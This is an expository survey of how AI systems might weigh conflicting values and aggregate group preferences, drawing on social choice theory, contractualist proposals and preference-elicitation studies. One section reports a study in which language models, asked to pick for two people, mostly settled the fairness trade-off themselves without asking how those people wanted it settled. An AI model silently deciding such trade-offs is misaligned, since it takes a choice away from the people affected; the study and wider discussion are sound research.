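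Their proposal would still protect Ruth while she decides. Her assistant couldn't flatter her about her unfinished chapters to get her onto the plane, or understate how ill her father is. But the proposal wouldn't determine how much weight she should give the book. Kazeev and Phan think AI should adapt to the user wherever no external benchmark establishes which side of a trade-off is right, and there is no benchmark for how many months of writing her father's company is worth.

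## Letting the group choose the rule

Ruth can decide for herself how to weigh her father against her book, but when the town uses a rule to weigh the park against the clinic, residents who reject that rule still have to live with the result. Supporters of the fourth position therefore think the residents should choose the rule through a procedure they can accept, such as a vote or a negotiation, and the system should apply the rule they choose.

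Asking each resident privately for their meta-preferences about weighing and adding up the answers would mean using a rule that nobody has agreed to. Residents also wouldn't have to defend their answers. A resident who thinks newcomers should count for half as much as everyone else could say so in a survey without explaining it to the newcomers, as he would have to in a public meeting.

### The contractualist case

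Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a version of this position for AI. They call it contractualist, after the philosophical tradition in which rules get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them. They reject the idea, often defended with Harsanyi's theorem, that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

One of their objections is that people's answers may not measure what a developer needs to know. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a sensible way to estimate how much users would enjoy the model, but a poor way to decide whether it should write such stories, because nobody asked the users about the law or the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly,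 if most of the people who rate a model's output don't notice certain kinds of demeaning images, counting all their judgements equally will let those images through. It may be better to ask the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know more about it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to maximising combined preferences even if somebody had measured the right ones. They argue that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply. They also think that planning for the preferences of all humanity is computationally intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartially benevolent planner. They argue that an attempt would concentrate power, and they expect the planner would end up following its creators' values.

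Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have people negotiate standards for each kind of system, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars and limits on harmful language for assistants. Self-interested parties can accept such standards because each party gains, and the standards leave most details open. They also lean towards a stricter test, under which developers should be able to justify a system's standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

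The objections about computation and incentives apply to one planner for all of humanity. They barely apply to a town's assistant that adds up ten people's ratings, so for small groups the case against aggregation rests on the objection about justification. Agreed standards can also leave a choice undecided. A town could agree that its system must not lie or break the law, and those standards would still permit both the park and the clinic.

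When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that each party could run its own system if it has little effect on outsiders. The residents can't do this because they have only one field. They also suggest that a system could follow the standards people would agree to if they bargained. This has the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because a designer has to specify the imagined negotiation, and different specifications could produce different agreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

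### Rules hidden in training

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that a standard way of training language models already contains a rule for combining preferences, though developers rarely present it as one.

In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model described earlier, with scores in place of utilities. It treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement, so when people really disagree, the reward model merges their views into a single score for each answer.

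With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 55 people out of 100 rank answer A first, C second and B third, and the other 45 rank C first, B second and A third.

| Answer | Average share preferring it in a comparison | Majority contests won |
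|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 2 |
| B | 22.5% | 0 |
| C | 72.5% | 1 |

C has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to C. But many developers treat minority votes as noise and first replace each set of votes with the majority's verdict. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so discarding the minority votes puts A first and changes whose preferences prevail.

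The list of answers also affects the result. Suppose B is a clumsier wording of C. Without B on the list, A would beat C by 55 to 45 under either rule. Adding B makes C win under the Borda rule, even though everyone likes B less than C. Language models often produce many wordings of the same answer, so this can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the result.

A reasonable defence of the Borda rule is that it tends to favour answers few people strongly object to, though critics say this also favours bland ones. A group might choose the rule after hearing both arguments, but here the group gets it without any discussion. Writing a constitution of principles for the model doesn't avoid the problem, as Halpern and colleagues point out, because someone still has to combine people's views about the principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict.

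### What language models do when nobody has chosen a rule

The same thing can happen after training, when two people ask a language model to choose something for both of them. Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on such requests in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026). Each case gave two people's ratings of five options and asked for one recommendation. Du generated 1,000 cases with random ratings from 0 to 10 and built another 1,000 from film ratings by users of the MovieLens website.

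In 600 cases of each kind, the option with the highest total differed from the option with the highest minimum. One of Du's examples is:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, 10, but gives "You" only 1. D has a total of 8 and gives each person 4, so it has the highest minimum.

Every model saw every case under three sets of instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. The first set didn't mention how to combine the ratings. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if different reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. The third let the model pick a reasonable approach and asked it to explain briefly what it had done.

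When the request specified no rule and the total and the minimum favoured different options, GPT recommended a single option 93.3 per cent of the time, Claude 97.9 per cent and Qwen 96.1 per cent. In those cases, the models settled a question about fairness between two people without first asking how those people wanted to settle it. When the instructions let the models choose the approach, all three always recommended an option.

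The models differed in what they recommended. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the highest minimum.

| Model | No rule specified, random ratings | No rule specified, film ratings | Model may choose, random ratings | Model may choose, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 55.6 | 79.2 | 58.3 |
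| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 26.9 | 52.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 | 86.0 |

With no rule specified, GPT almost always acted as if it were adding up the ratings when they were random, but did so only slightly more than half the time with film ratings. Claude favoured the worse-off person in most cases of both kinds. When given explicit permission to choose, Claude and Qwen favoured the highest total more often. GPT did so less often with random ratings and showed no reliable change with film ratings. The prompt giving permission also asked for an explanation, so the permission may not account for the whole change.

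In the example above, GPT and Qwen recommended C when they were free to choose, and Claude recommended D. The person who rated C at 1 would therefore have done better with a different company's model. Such differences can't be explained by an inability to apply the rules, because when Du told the models which rule to use in 250 of the random cases, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials.

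None of the models had a fixed rule of its own, either. When Du repeated an identical request without specifying a rule, GPT's choice changed in 8 per cent of cases, Claude's in 20.4 per cent and Qwen's in 10 per cent. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurant changed the models' choices in 15.2, 20 and 17.6 per cent of cases respectively, and presenting them as travel options did so in 14.8, 24 and 14.4 per cent. The same two users could therefore get a different balance between them because the topic changed or because they repeated the request.

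When instructed to leave the trade-off to the user, GPT recommended an option in only one of its 1,200 cases, and the other models never did. The models nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user which one to use. This is evidence that they can follow an instruction to consult the user, but the first condition suggests that they rarely do so unprompted.

The instruction didn't forbid every recommendation, and the models still made some. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 82.8 per cent. When their favourites differed but one option had both the highest total and the highest minimum, GPT recommended that option 1 per cent of the time, Claude 65.3 per cent and Qwen 20.3 per cent. GPT's low rate isn't clearly a mistake, because another reasonable rule might have picked a different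 option.

Du tested only two people at a time, in single exchanges, with numerical ratings on a common scale. Even when a model chose the option with the highest total rating, that doesn't prove it added up the ratings. People rarely state their preferences as numbers in ordinary conversation, which would make a hidden rule even harder to notice.

### Voting on the voting rule

The obvious way for the group to choose the rule is to vote on it. In the earlier example, nine of the ten people value options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.8, while the tenth values them at 0, 1 and 0.7. The sum selects A, and max-min selects C. If the ten have to choose between these two rules and care only about results, the nine prefer the sum and the tenth prefers max-min.

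The group now needs a rule for choosing between these rules. If it adds up everyone's utilities, the sum scores 9 and max-min scores 7.9, so it chooses the sum. If it compares the lowest utilities, the sum scores 0 and max-min scores 0.7, so it chooses max-min. Each rule selects itself, so the group still has to choose between them.

A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself when the group uses it to choose among rules. A rule that fails this consistency test would select a different rule. On fixed utility scales, though, passing is no reason to favor a rule that scores each option separately and picks the highest score, because every such rule passes. The option that wins from a full list also wins from any shorter list that includes it.

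The test is much harder to pass for rules that use only people's rankings. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, considered rules that treat all options alike and choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. He called a rule universally self-selective if it chooses itself whatever people's rankings are and whatever other rules are on the list. He proved that with three or more options, the only rules that pass are dictatorships, which always pick one particular person's favourite. A dictatorship passes because the dictator can't do better under any other rule.

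Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example of a democratic rule failing to select itself. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on, so b wins with 9 points to a's 8. The three voters then use the Borda rule to choose between the Borda rule and the dictatorship of the first voter. The dictatorship would pick a, which two of the three prefer to b, so the Borda rule selects the dictatorship.

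The second voter supports the dictator only because they both want the same thing. Koray's theorem assumes that people judge rules by their immediate results, so it leaves out anyone who objects to dictatorship even when it would benefit them, which is a meta-preference about weighing. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy that makes the opposite assumption, that people judge rules only by their intrinsic merits, and they think a future approach might combine the two. If Armstrong is right that most strong views about methods are attempts to help a particular value, Koray's assumption is closer to the truth than Houy's.

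Koray's test also compares a rule with every possible rival, including absurd ones. Koray and Slinko consider a constitution that excludes some of these in advance, permitting only rules that never pick an option when everyone prefers another. With at least three voters, one more kind of rule then passes the test. It removes every option that everyone likes less than some other option, then picks whichever remaining option a particular person likes least. They point out that this rule gives nobody an unfair advantage, but few towns would adopt it.

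### Rules that last

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, require only that a rule already in force survive attempts to replace it, not that it choose itself when used to pick from a list of rules.

In their model, a group votes on proposed changes, and a change passes if it gets at least *s* votes. People don't know what the proposals will be, but each knows how likely they are to support one. The quota *s* is self-stable if, for every other quota, fewer than *s* people prefer it to *s*. The group would then never vote to change its quota.

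One of Barberà and Jackson's examples has ten voters. Six each have a 99 per cent chance of supporting a change, and four each have a 1 per cent chance. The first six would most like a quota of 4. If a proposal has exactly four supporters, all four almost certainly come from this group, so each of its members has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a supporter. With only three supporters, the chance is just under a half. By similar reasoning, the other four voters would most like a quota of 8.

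An ordinary majority of 6 isn't self-stable, because the six can lower the quota to 4. But 4 isn't self-stable either, because four votes are then enough to raise it. The cautious voters could move it to 8, where it would stay, because the six don't have the eight votes needed to change it. The six would then be worse off than under the majority rule they abolished. Only 7 and 8 are self-stable in this group.

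Some groups have no self-stable quota. For example, suppose three of five voters prefer a quota of 2, one prefers 3 and one prefers 4. At a quota of 3, the three who prefer 2 have enough votes to lower it to 2, but then the other two have enough votes to raise it back to 3.

Majority rule does much better when everyone is equally likely to support change. Each person is then more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one, however the vote splits, so everyone wants the larger group to win. This remains true even if everyone is very unlikely to support change. People disagree about quotas because they expect to be on different sides of the vote.

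Barberà and Jackson's solution is a constitution with one quota for ordinary decisions and another for changing that quota. Majority rule that only a unanimous vote can change is always self-stable. In the group of ten, requiring seven votes for a change would be enough, since only six people want a lower quota. A high quota for ordinary decisions is fragile if a smaller vote can change it. Until 2000, California required two-thirds of voters to approve certain taxes and bonds for schools, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent voted to lower it to 55 per cent, a share that would have met neither threshold.

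Barberà and Jackson explain which constitutions last and make no claim about which are best. Requiring unanimity protects whatever rule the group starts with, good or bad, because any one person can block a change.

### Bargaining in a moral parliament

A vote on rules records which rule each person prefers and leaves little room for compromise. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates negotiate, and can give way on issues that are minor under their theory in return for support on more important ones. For a group, the delegates could represent people's values in proportion to how many people hold them.

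If the majority always wins, nine delegates have no reason to bargain with a tenth. In one version of the proposal, the delegates therefore negotiate as if a motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes. Suppose the ten people face the same choice among A, B and C every month. Without a deal, A has a 90 per cent chance of passing and B has a 10 per cent chance. Each of the nine expects 0.9 a month, and the tenth expects 0.1.

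The nine would refuse to have C every month, because it gives them only 0.8. But if the group chooses C one month in three and A in the others, each of the nine gets about 0.93 on average and the tenth gets about 0.23. Everyone does better than without a deal, and this holds whenever C's share of the months is between one in seven and one in two.

The parliament still needs a way to pick a point in that range. A standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, applies the Nash product to the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If each of the ten people is a party, the group takes C about 18 per cent of the time. If nine of them form one party and the tenth person is another, it takes C about 32 per cent of the time. Choosing the number of parties is therefore a decision about weights, as choosing a scale was in the earlier sections.

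What happens without a deal matters even more. The tenth person gets nothing if the fallback is majority rule, but at least something if it is proportional chances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the view that an agreement can be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. But people who disagree about how much each of them should count will probably also disagree about which starting position is fair.

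### Who starts the process, and who controls it

The fourth position is attractive because it takes disagreement about weighing seriously. A resident who loses a vote on the rule has at least heard the arguments and can try to change the rule later, unlike someone whose values a designer has scaled by their variance.

But the group needs a rule for making its first choice. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, whom Barberà and Jackson quote, asked about constitutional choices, "How is the rule itself chosen?" A vote can't fully settle this, because somebody has to decide how to count it and who can take part. In the town, somebody has to decide whether to include people who work there but live elsewhere, or children who will use the park for longer than anyone. (A single person faces a similar regress in deciding how to weigh her own views about weighing.) Starting with unanimity favors anyone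 who is happy with what happens when there is no agreement, even though it sounds neutral.

A majority can also pick the rule that suits it. Nine of the ten people will vote for the sum, and the tenth will get her worst outcome under a rule the group has approved. How bad this is depends on whether the same person always loses. If the person in the minority changes at random with each decision, everyone averages 0.9 when the group always takes the majority's favourite and 0.79 when it always takes the compromise, so even a cautious person could sensibly vote for the sum. But if the tenth person belongs to a small religious group whose members lose every time, the 0.9 average does not apply to her.

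Choosing the rule before anyone knows what the decisions will be helps in the first case, because people can't tell which rule will favour them. It doesn't help in the second, where everyone already knows who will usually lose. One remedy is to let minorities block options, which *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes as protection against exploitation by a majority. This protection is unreliable if the majority can vote to remove it.

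Even in a group of two, the person who chooses the rule can pick one that favors them. In Du's example, the model instructed to leave the trade-off to the user explained that C had the highest total and D the highest minimum, and asked which approach she wanted. The user was one of the two people affected and had rated C at 1 and D at 4. She could get the option she preferred by saying that she believed in protecting the worse-off person. The other person, who had rated C at 9, had no say in the rule.

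## Whether people have stable preferences about weighing, and whether an AI system can learn them

The user in Du's example might sincerely believe in protecting the worse-off person, might only claim to, or might have had no view before the model's question. A system that follows people's meta-preferences about weighing has to distinguish these cases. If most people are like Tom, the first position will differ little from a fixed rule.

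### A food charity sets its own weights

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. Staff used to choose a recipient for each donation by hand, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to the neediest places would mean longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the charity's staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers design an algorithm to make this trade-off.

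Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, each described by up to eight facts, such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since its last donation. A program then fitted weights to the participant's answers. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each fact. They later saw both models side by side, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their views. For each new donation, each participant's chosen model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.

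The researchers also asked whether all these models should count equally. In *WeBuildAI*, all but one participant thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Thirteen of 15 people gave the staff the most because they run the operation and know it best. Fourteen gave donors the least or tied them for least, and the donors agreed.

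So people with no training in the subject can form a view about weights, and the view need not favour themselves. The study is weaker evidence of how many people already hold such views, because the researchers raised the subject. They also didn't measure how strongly anyone felt or ask again months later. They started with 23 volunteers, nearly all of them white, and 15 completed every session. The people who eat the food took no part, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Participants chose only the weights, because the researchers had already picked the Borda rule. Participants found that rule democratic, but they weren't choosing it over other rules.

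One participant, the director of a shelter and food pantry, chose a rule he had written over a model fitted to his comparisons, although the model predicted 45 of his 50 answers in a later test and the rule predicted only 38. He thought a policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. A system that kept the more accurate model would have overruled his view about how to treat his own judgements. Ten of the 15 participants who chose between a rule and a fitted model preferred the model, mostly because they thought it represented them better. For many of them it was also the model they had built last, so it reflected their most recent thinking.

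### Choosing a compromise

People who have never thought about aggregation rules may still consistently prefer the results of one. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested this with American adults on an online work platform. Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit. These two were the main contenders:

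| Savings for the three groups, in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the first proposal and the Nash product favours the second. Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed and collected 216 responses under each of four conditions. In one condition, participants saw only the numbers. In the others, they also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both.

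When participants saw at least one chart, 67 to 76 per cent of responses matched the product and 11 to 18 per cent matched the sum. When they saw only numbers, 54 per cent matched the product and 17 per cent matched the sum. Participants who saw only numbers may have found the task hard, because when the two rules agreed on the best option, only 42 per cent of their responses matched it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The product also did better than max-min, and better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty, wherever the two gave different answers.

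This is good evidence that many Americans dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they prefer the Nash product as a rule. The word "compromise" may suggest that every group should get something, and a question about the best use of public money might have produced different answers. The product's ranking of the proposals also depends on where we set zero. If each group had already saved 100 dollars and we counted those savings, the first proposal would have the higher product, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. Someone who still chose the equal split would no longer be following the product.

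The participants weren't members of the groups either, so the experiment didn't test what they would accept when their own interests were at stake. Its results could still help a designer choose a default for decisions between groups, since a default is easier to defend if most people find it reasonable. But the designer can't infer from these results what a particular person wants.

The two rules often agree, and then it doesn't matter which one people use. They disagreed in 17 per cent of Moore and colleagues' randomly generated scenarios, but in only 89 of 12,600 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. These rates depend heavily on how researchers turn the dilemmas into numbers.

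### Comparing values directly

A system can ask people to compare values directly instead of asking about outcomes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a method for this called moral graph elicitation, which collects values from many users and links them in a graph. Each link records a context, two values, and a judgement that the second value is wiser than the first in that context.

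If Ruth took part, the context might be being offered work while a parent is ill. One value might be finishing what she has started, and the other spending time with people while she still can. A link from the first to the second would record something close to her actual view, which her past choices don't show.

However, the link only shows which value is judged wiser, not how much more it should count. A system can't learn from it whether Ruth's father should outweigh a weekend of writing, six months of it or her whole career. The system could ask about each of these as a separate context, but it would need many more answers. Asking which value is wiser may also elicit a different kind of judgement from asking which should count for more in one's own life. Ruth could think that complete devotion to a sick parent is wiser than her own attitude and still not want to live that way.

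### Opinions that change during the conversation

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American adults, recruited online from the general public, about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants discussed which facts about patients were relevant, chose between pairs of patients and explained their reasoning.

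Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decisions. Participants also combined the facts in different ways. Some gave patients points for each favourable feature, and some ignored most features to make the decision easier. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, under which a fact matters only past a certain point or matters more in some ranges than others. A weighted sum in which each extra year of age counts the same would misrepresent these ten.

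People can change their minds and still have a real view. In her comparisons, one volunteer in *WeBuildAI* sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she wrote her scoring rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then used further comparisons to check whether she could apply that consistently. Her later view seems more reliable than her earlier answers because she noticed the inconsistency and resolved it.

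Deciding what to do is harder when the method for learning people's preferences affects the result. Many participants in *WeBuildAI* found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations, and one said writing rules felt "robotic". In some cases the method seemed to influence the rules people made. If Ruth's father counts for more when she imagines an evening with him than when she distributes points on a form, someone has to decide which answer to use, and she may have no view on that.

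Neither study can show how stable people's views are over the long term. Keswani and colleagues spoke to each person only once, although they cite earlier work in which people answered the same scenario differently at different times. Their participants also judged strangers, so the results may not apply to conflicts in a person's own life. Ruth has known her father for decades and could have a much firmer view about him than about two imaginary patients.

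### Predicting the missing answers

Armstrong's procedure needs answers to far more questions than anyone could be asked, so an AI would have to predict most of the answers. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared language models with people on similar kidney decisions. In one experiment, eight models each made the same 14 choices 60 times. Among the human participants, 17.3 per cent of responses went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models, depending on the model.

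The models mostly agreed with people when patients differed only in age or drinking habits, but disagreed with them when several facts conflicted. For example, most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. After further training on a small number of human decisions, they agreed with people more and expressed more indecision, but they still didn't match human uncertainty closely.

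GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now well behind the best available, and the main comparison was with a whole group's answers, not with one person's. But the study points to a risk for any system that fills in missing answers. Such a system might infer from Ruth's profile that she firmly puts family before work, when she is torn between them. If it then treated this prediction as a strong meta-preference, it would override the default because of a view she doesn't hold.

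### What people ask for in their own words

The studies so far asked people about weights, compromises or particular cases. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers to a survey that asked, in general terms, how an AI language model should behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers in 75 countries.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of respondents. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. Two people who want truthfulness to count for more could therefore want opposite changes, and a system that gave a weight only to the word "truthfulness" would make the wrong change for one of them. Respondents disagreed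 more openly about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

Many answers distinguished between what the AI should do by default and what it should do at a user's request. For example, a person might want polite language by default but blunt criticism when they ask for it. This is a simple preference about weighing, because it specifies when one value should give way to another. People expressed it without being asked about trade-offs.

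The survey probably understates how much people care about weighing. Answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent took 13 minutes to answer all of the roughly 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded which values each person mentioned and whether the person was for or against those values, but not how the person wanted to trade them off. Two human coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

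### Priorities that apply to a whole rule

Many systems learn people's preferences from their choices between two options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that such comparisons can miss preferences about how values are weighed. They consider a person who wants an automated decision rule to follow several priorities. Some of these priorities are inseparable, meaning that how the rule should decide one case to satisfy them depends on how it decides other cases.

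Suppose a charity has one delivery on Monday and one on Tuesday, and two shelters, North and South. The manager wants each shelter to get one delivery and doesn't mind which comes first. Four rules are possible:

| Monday | Tuesday | Her view |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | bad |
| North | South | good |
| South | North | good |
| South | South | bad |

A system asks her whether the North or South shelter should get Monday's delivery. Either answer could be part of a good rule or a bad one, so she has no reason to prefer either shelter for that delivery, or for Tuesday's. If she has to answer, she might as well toss a coin, and her answers will look like those of someone who doesn't care who gets the food. The system could then send everything to North, which is one of the two results she wanted to avoid.

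More questions of the same kind won't help, because a manager who really doesn't care would give the same answers. Flanigan and Si show that the most strongly inseparable priorities disappear completely from such data, and that a learner can't detect them even if it knows they might exist. The standard statistical models for comparisons, including the Boltzmann model when there are two options, assume no such priorities exist. Flanigan and Si's examples of inseparable priorities include equal treatment and avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups. If Ruth wants neither her book nor her father to lose every time, that is another inseparable priority.

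A designer can sometimes put the missing information into each question. The comparisons in *WeBuildAI* stated how many donations each organisation had received in the last three months, so a participant who wanted an even spread could favour those that had received few. But this works only when the designer has guessed in advance which past facts matter.

A second problem with forced comparisons is that the standard models treat two kinds of indecision alike. A person may be unable to choose because two strong priorities conflict, as when a runaway trolley could spare either her mother or a thousand strangers, or because nothing is at stake, as in a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The models treat both cases as a near-tie between two scores, although in the first she cares a great deal about each side.

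Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled such conflicts in ways the system didn't expect, such as by always putting one priority first or by choosing at random. The system learned less accurately from them, much less on some measures and only slightly less on others. When the simulated people could instead report that they were undecided, the system often needed considerably fewer questions. This is encouraging for the first position, because a system needs that report before it applies a default.

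One proposal is to ask people to state their priorities in words and then interpret their comparisons in that light. A single sentence from the charity's manager would convey priorities that no number of comparisons could. The proposal still needs a test with real people, who may state priorities they don't apply or overlook some they do.

### What behaviour leaves open

A system might avoid asking at all and infer Ruth's views from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result shows why behaviour isn't enough. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions. The two together produce her policy π, which is everything she would do in every situation:

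*p*(*R*) = π

An observer who knew all of π would still have one equation with two unknowns. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ruth always chooses her book. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| The book more than time with her father | She picks what she wants most |
| Time with her father more than the book | She picks what she wants least |
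| Neither | Habit makes her pick the book |

All three predict the same choices, including choices she hasn't made yet, so more observations can't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because it may favour an absurd account over the true one. A realistic account of Ruth would have to describe her wants, her weak will, her limited attention and much else. Someone who already has a full description of her behaviour can give a much shorter account by adding that she wants to do exactly what she does or, in a few more words, that she wants the opposite and always fails.

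Asking Ruth doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because speaking is behaviour too. Her remark that she neglects her father could be a considered judgement, passing guilt or a request for reassurance. Friends can usually tell which because they share many assumptions about how people talk. A designer can build similar assumptions into a system, so the result doesn't make value learning impossible, but those assumptions will partly determine what the system concludes about her.

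### When choices could reveal meta-preferences

Economists faced a related problem after Sen argued that people act from commitment as well as self-interest. In revealed preference theory, if someone chooses *x* when *y* was available, she doesn't prefer *y*. But if she has two motives, her choice no longer shows which one led to it. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, set out conditions under which choices could still be evidence of meta-preferences.

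He defines people's self-interested preferences as ones that differ between at least some individuals, and meta-preferences as ones that the members of a group share because they can all see a common interest. He then makes five assumptions. A person who chooses *x* doesn't strictly prefer *y* from either motive. The person prefers *x* from at least one of the two motives. Without further information, a choice is equally likely to reflect either motive. Everyone is equally likely to act from self-interest. One person's self-interest is independent of another's.

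For one person, these assumptions leave the motive undecided. Someone who gives to charity may be acting on principle or trying to win friends. For a group, agreement is informative, because people whose interests differ are unlikely to agree by chance. Suppose there is an even chance that a group shares a meta-preference for *x*, and otherwise it has none. Suppose also that each person's self-interest independently has an even chance of favouring *x*. If all *n* members choose *x*, the probability that they share the meta-preference is

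1 / (1 + 2^(−*n*))

This is about 67 per cent for one person, 80 per cent for two and 99.9 per cent for ten. (The even chances are illustrative; Silva-Leander proves only that the probability doesn't fall as a group grows and approaches 1 for an unlimited one.)

The independence assumption matters most, and it often fails. If ten residents who vote for a park all own houses beside the field, their agreement shows very little about principle. Silva-Leander also assumes that nobody is under pressure and that everyone has enough information and equal influence, and he accepts that these conditions may never hold in practice.

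His method could help a town more than it helps Ruth. He suggests taking the weights for measures of welfare from a budget that an elected parliament has debated instead of from market prices. But Ruth's view about her father is hers alone, and under his definition a view is a meta-preference only if other people share it. To learn her view, a system would have to ask her and make some assumption about what her answer means.

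### When people give bad instructions

An AI system could ask people how to weigh their values, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner warns that people "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". If he doesn't trust an AI, he trusts it even less after more steps of reasoning about how to reason. A mistake about how to combine values can affect all of them, whereas a mistake about a specific preference, such as one about bacon, affects only one value.

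Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that a value she never acts on isn't a real value and shouldn't count. She is probably thinking of the Italian course she keeps meaning to take. But she has usually chosen the book over her father, so a system that applied this rule literally might give her father very little weight.

Steiner agrees that Armstrong's scheme needs people's views about meta-reasoning, but he thinks this is because it asks for many separate judgements without building an explicit model of the person that could make them consistent. He would rather rely on a large model that learns much of this structure itself. The system might then have fewer odd instructions to follow, but its designers would still need a way to tell whether it had learned the right structure.

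The best reply, from the discussion under Steiner's post, is that the system could look for every reasonable interpretation of what a person has said, construct cases where they conflict, and ask the person about those cases. Before adopting Ruth's principle, it would ask whether she meant it to apply to her father. She would say no, and the system would narrow the principle or drop it.

Some evidence suggests that this works for ordinary decisions. In *WeBuildAI*, participants tried out their scoring rules on a few comparisons and adjusted them. When they later saw graphs of the fitted models, some noticed rules they disagreed with, such as one that gave more and more weight to larger organisations.

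The discussion also notes that the reply is limited, because the cases on which interpretations disagree tend to be the hard ones, where people's answers are least reliable. People may still answer confidently, or say something foolish about a distant situation because it makes them look good now, and the system could then treat its worst evidence as its strongest. Checking consequences with the person is therefore a good safeguard for Ruth's residency but not for the distant future, where Armstrong's utility function would also have to apply. In such cases it seems safer for a system to give little weight to what people say about method, even if that means relying more on the default.

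Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Full-Stack Alignment*, arguing that adding meta-preferences to a theory of preferences doesn't make it self-sufficient, because someone still has to judge which preferences are authentic, and the theory can't supply that judgement. A system could also ask about infinitely many comparisons, and choosing among them depends on ideas about value. To find out whether Ruth values integrity, it has to know that a conflict between truth and kindness is worth asking about, so it must already have some idea of what integrity is.

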